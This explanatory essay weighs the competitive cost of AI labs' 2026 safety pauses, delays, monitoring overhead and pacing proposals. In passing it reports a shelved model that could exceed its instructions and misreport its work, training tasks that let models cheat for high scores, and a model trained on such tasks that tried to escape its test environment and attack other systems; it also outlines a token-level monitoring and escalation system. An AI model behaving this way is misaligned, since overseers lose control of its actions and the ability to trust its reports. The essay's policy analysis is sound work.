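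Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reported that the company had paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which its models train. Most of this training had resumed by then. In April, before that summer's incidents, the company had also frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

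In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, Amodei says in an essay of 30 November quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted more time to align the model and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

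Neither lab stopped work entirely. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the August pauses as partial and far short of what campaigners for a pause want.

### Weeks of delay and months of lead

In the same essay, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A lab's lead may be much shorter than these figures, so a six-week delay could erase it.

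Anthropic's longest delay was to Mythos, which it held back from February to June. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His estimate is the nearest thing to a measurement of what a lab lost through restraint, but he has an interest in showing that Anthropic made a sacrifice. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced several of the choices that set Anthropic back.

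The next table compares each delay with a three-month lead. It also applies Gan's formula for the odds of winning to three labs that are equal except that one is late. Gan's value for decisiveness is 0.075 a month, and the last column uses ten times that. These figures are illustrations, not published results.

| Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Chance of the prize, Gan's decisiveness | Chance, ten times as decisive |
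|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September: 11 days | 12% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| OpenAI, August: 2 weeks | 15% | 32.6% | 26.2% |
| Anthropic, next pretraining: 6 weeks | 46% | 31.1% | 15.1% |
| Anthropic, Mythos: 4 months | 133% | 27.0% | 2.4% |

Without any delay, each lab would have a 33.3% chance. If Gan's value is right, none of these delays was ruinous. If the race is ten times as decisive, a lab could withstand OpenAI's pauses but not many delays as long as the one for Mythos. The six-week delay is close to the forty days that the restrained lab loses on a model that takes its rivals a year. But the restrained lab loses that time on every model, while Anthropic has announced the delay for only one.

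The table probably overstates how far the training pauses set labs back, because it counts a paused lab as making no progress. A lab that stops reinforcement learning can still run smaller experiments, collect data and fix its software. OpenAI did say that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but not how long the delays were.

OpenAI and Anthropic also held back at about the same time, and in August both had stopped some of their riskiest training. If two of three labs each lose two weeks, each one's chance of winning falls only from 33.3% to 32.9% at Gan's decisiveness, and the third lab's rises to 34.1%. For the two labs that pause, a shared delay works much like a common rule, even though neither agreed to one. The August pauses are therefore weak evidence of what happens to a lab that holds back alone. OpenAI's September pause may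 be a better example, but it lasted only 11 days.

### Sales during a pause

A pause in training doesn't stop a lab from releasing models it has already trained. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Going by the dates, this was during its own training pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began, which is too little time to have built the model.

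Anthropic had likewise released Claude Fable 5.1 around the end of its August pause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that the model had finished training well before then and had spent the last few weeks in pre-release checks. If three months usually pass between the paused stage of training and a release, a lab's sales in August depend on what it trained in May. Revenue just before and after a pause therefore can't show what the pause cost. Any loss would come later, when customers compare the delayed model with what rivals are selling.

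OpenAI had more demand than it could serve soon after its first pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra left the company short of compute, so it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A lab in that position may lose little by being late. If it can serve 100 customers and 120 want to buy, losing 15 of them to a rival doesn't reduce its revenue until it has enough compute to serve everyone.

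Shelving a model has a more direct cost, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue that a better version would have brought in. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised revenue by 10% for three months, until another model replaced it. Shelving it would then cost 2.5% of a year's revenue. The true figure could be lower. OpenAI had designed the model to do complex work with less human help, and businesses have reason to avoid such a model if it exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that safety always involves a trade-off. In this case, though, customers would also have wanted some of the safety that the model lacked.

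The training pauses should be compared with carrying on and risking further trouble, because a lab that has just had a security incident may have another if it changes nothing. Suppose a pause costs 1% of a year's revenue and another serious incident would cost 20%. The pause pays for itself if it makes such an incident at least five percentage points less likely, in which case even a lab with no concern for anyone else would pause. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is more informative because, by its own account, no incident forced it to act.

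Even that decision has a commercial side. A thief who copied a model's weights would get the results of the training without paying for it, so protecting the weights also protects the lab's lead. In the terms of the earlier models, Anthropic gave up six weeks partly to make imitation harder.

The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, and techtrenches.dev reports that its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei published the essay. The site infers that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost, but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus. Investors therefore knew about most of the delay before trading began, and any loss they expected from it was presumably already in the price.

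### The running cost of safeguards

OpenAI has published one direct measure of a continuing safety tax. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model rather than adjusting its weights). Detectors check every token, or piece of text, that the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

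The 20% applies only to monitored work, so the lab's total overhead depends on how much of its compute that work uses. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. It also monitors any use of Astra with tools. Suppose half of a lab's research compute goes to monitored inference. The same research then needs 110 units of compute instead of 100, so a lab with a fixed budget does 9% less of it. The loss is 5% if a quarter of the compute goes to monitored inference, and 17% if all of it does.

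The middle case, a 9% loss, is close to the restrained lab's tenth. Over a year, it is like stopping all research for 33 days, while OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days and stopped only part of its research. The monitoring could therefore slow research more than the pauses that led to it. It also continues from one model to the next, and when the loop gain is high, a permanent slowdown does far more damage than a single setback. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads, and a lab may find ways to monitor with less overhead as it gains experience.

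Customers bear some of the burden as well. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. It expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately intended. They are the performance tax that Leike wanted to measure, but OpenAI did not say how often they happen.

Anthropic has described what it gave up mainly in terms of staff and time. Most of the teams it reassigned in April had met their targets by early summer. If the 150 product engineers were away for two to three months, the company lost about 25 to 38 years of engineering work on its products. It also paused most new features, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security.

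Part of this spending may have made training more productive. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments. Some contained tasks that didn't work, and others let the model earn a high score by cheating. If a tenth of a lab's training had been wasted on such tasks, and fixing them made all of it useful, the lab would make up a full month of lost progress in about nine months. The freeze probably set Anthropic back by less than a month, since it stopped changes to the environments but not necessarily training on them.

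To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems far more than Anthropic's public models did. If a lab skipped these repairs, another incident might use up any time it saved.

### What the labs say about stopping alone

Anthropic once pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, it rolled back that pledge in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risk. Earlier versions had already allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new version sets public safety goals but describes them as "no hard commitments". The new policy also requires a risk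 report every three to six months.

Anthropic held back several times in the months after it dropped the pledge, so a lab may still restrain itself without a binding promise. But a promise, unlike a private decision, gives rivals something to respond to. In the earlier example of two evenly matched labs, restraint raised a lab's expected payoff only if its rival saw the commitment and believed it. Anthropic didn't disclose its April freeze until the end of August, and OpenAI appears to have announced its two-week pause only after it was over, so no rival could have slowed down in response to either.

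In September, Amodei argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly, and he promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). The same paper reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise. It also reports that Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Siddiqui reports that Altman also told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

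Evaluators inside the labs could make it easier to detect when a rival stops or restarts, which Fudenberg and Koh found very important. But neither the evaluators nor the voluntary White House accord of the same month can make anyone stop.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that a lab that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. No pause in 2026 came close to setting a lab back by years. A pause of a few weeks could do so only if increasing returns were strong or the lab had to keep pausing. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more persuasive about the pressure from investors. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic had entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. If payments were spread evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $1 billion a week whether or not it was training anything. During a pause,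 it could still use the computers to serve customers or do safety research, so not all of that money would be wasted.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts would last. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who welcomed the August pause. For her, pacing means that labs take enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

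Amodei's November essay proposes fixed delays. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he presented it as the second part of his September essay. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

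The 14-day wait should slow a lab's research only slightly for now. Suppose a lab trains a model subject to the wait every three months, and each one makes its researchers 20% more productive than the one before. The lab then uses the older model about 15% of the time and loses about 2.6% of its research output. If each new model doubled productivity instead, the lab would lose 7.7%. The loss grows as AI becomes more useful for AI research, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait matters most. Safety research is exempt, but a critic at techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts.

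OpenAI answered within hours with its own proposals. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it wants common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. OpenAI argues that such standards would keep more careful labs from being at a competitive disadvantage. It cites its own pause in training as an example, saying that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other labs applied comparable standards.

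Such a rule needs a measure of capability that works for every lab. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

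Outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay either. techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The site still holds that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But when Anthropic's next model comes out, rivals and investors won't know how much earlier it would have arrived without the delay.
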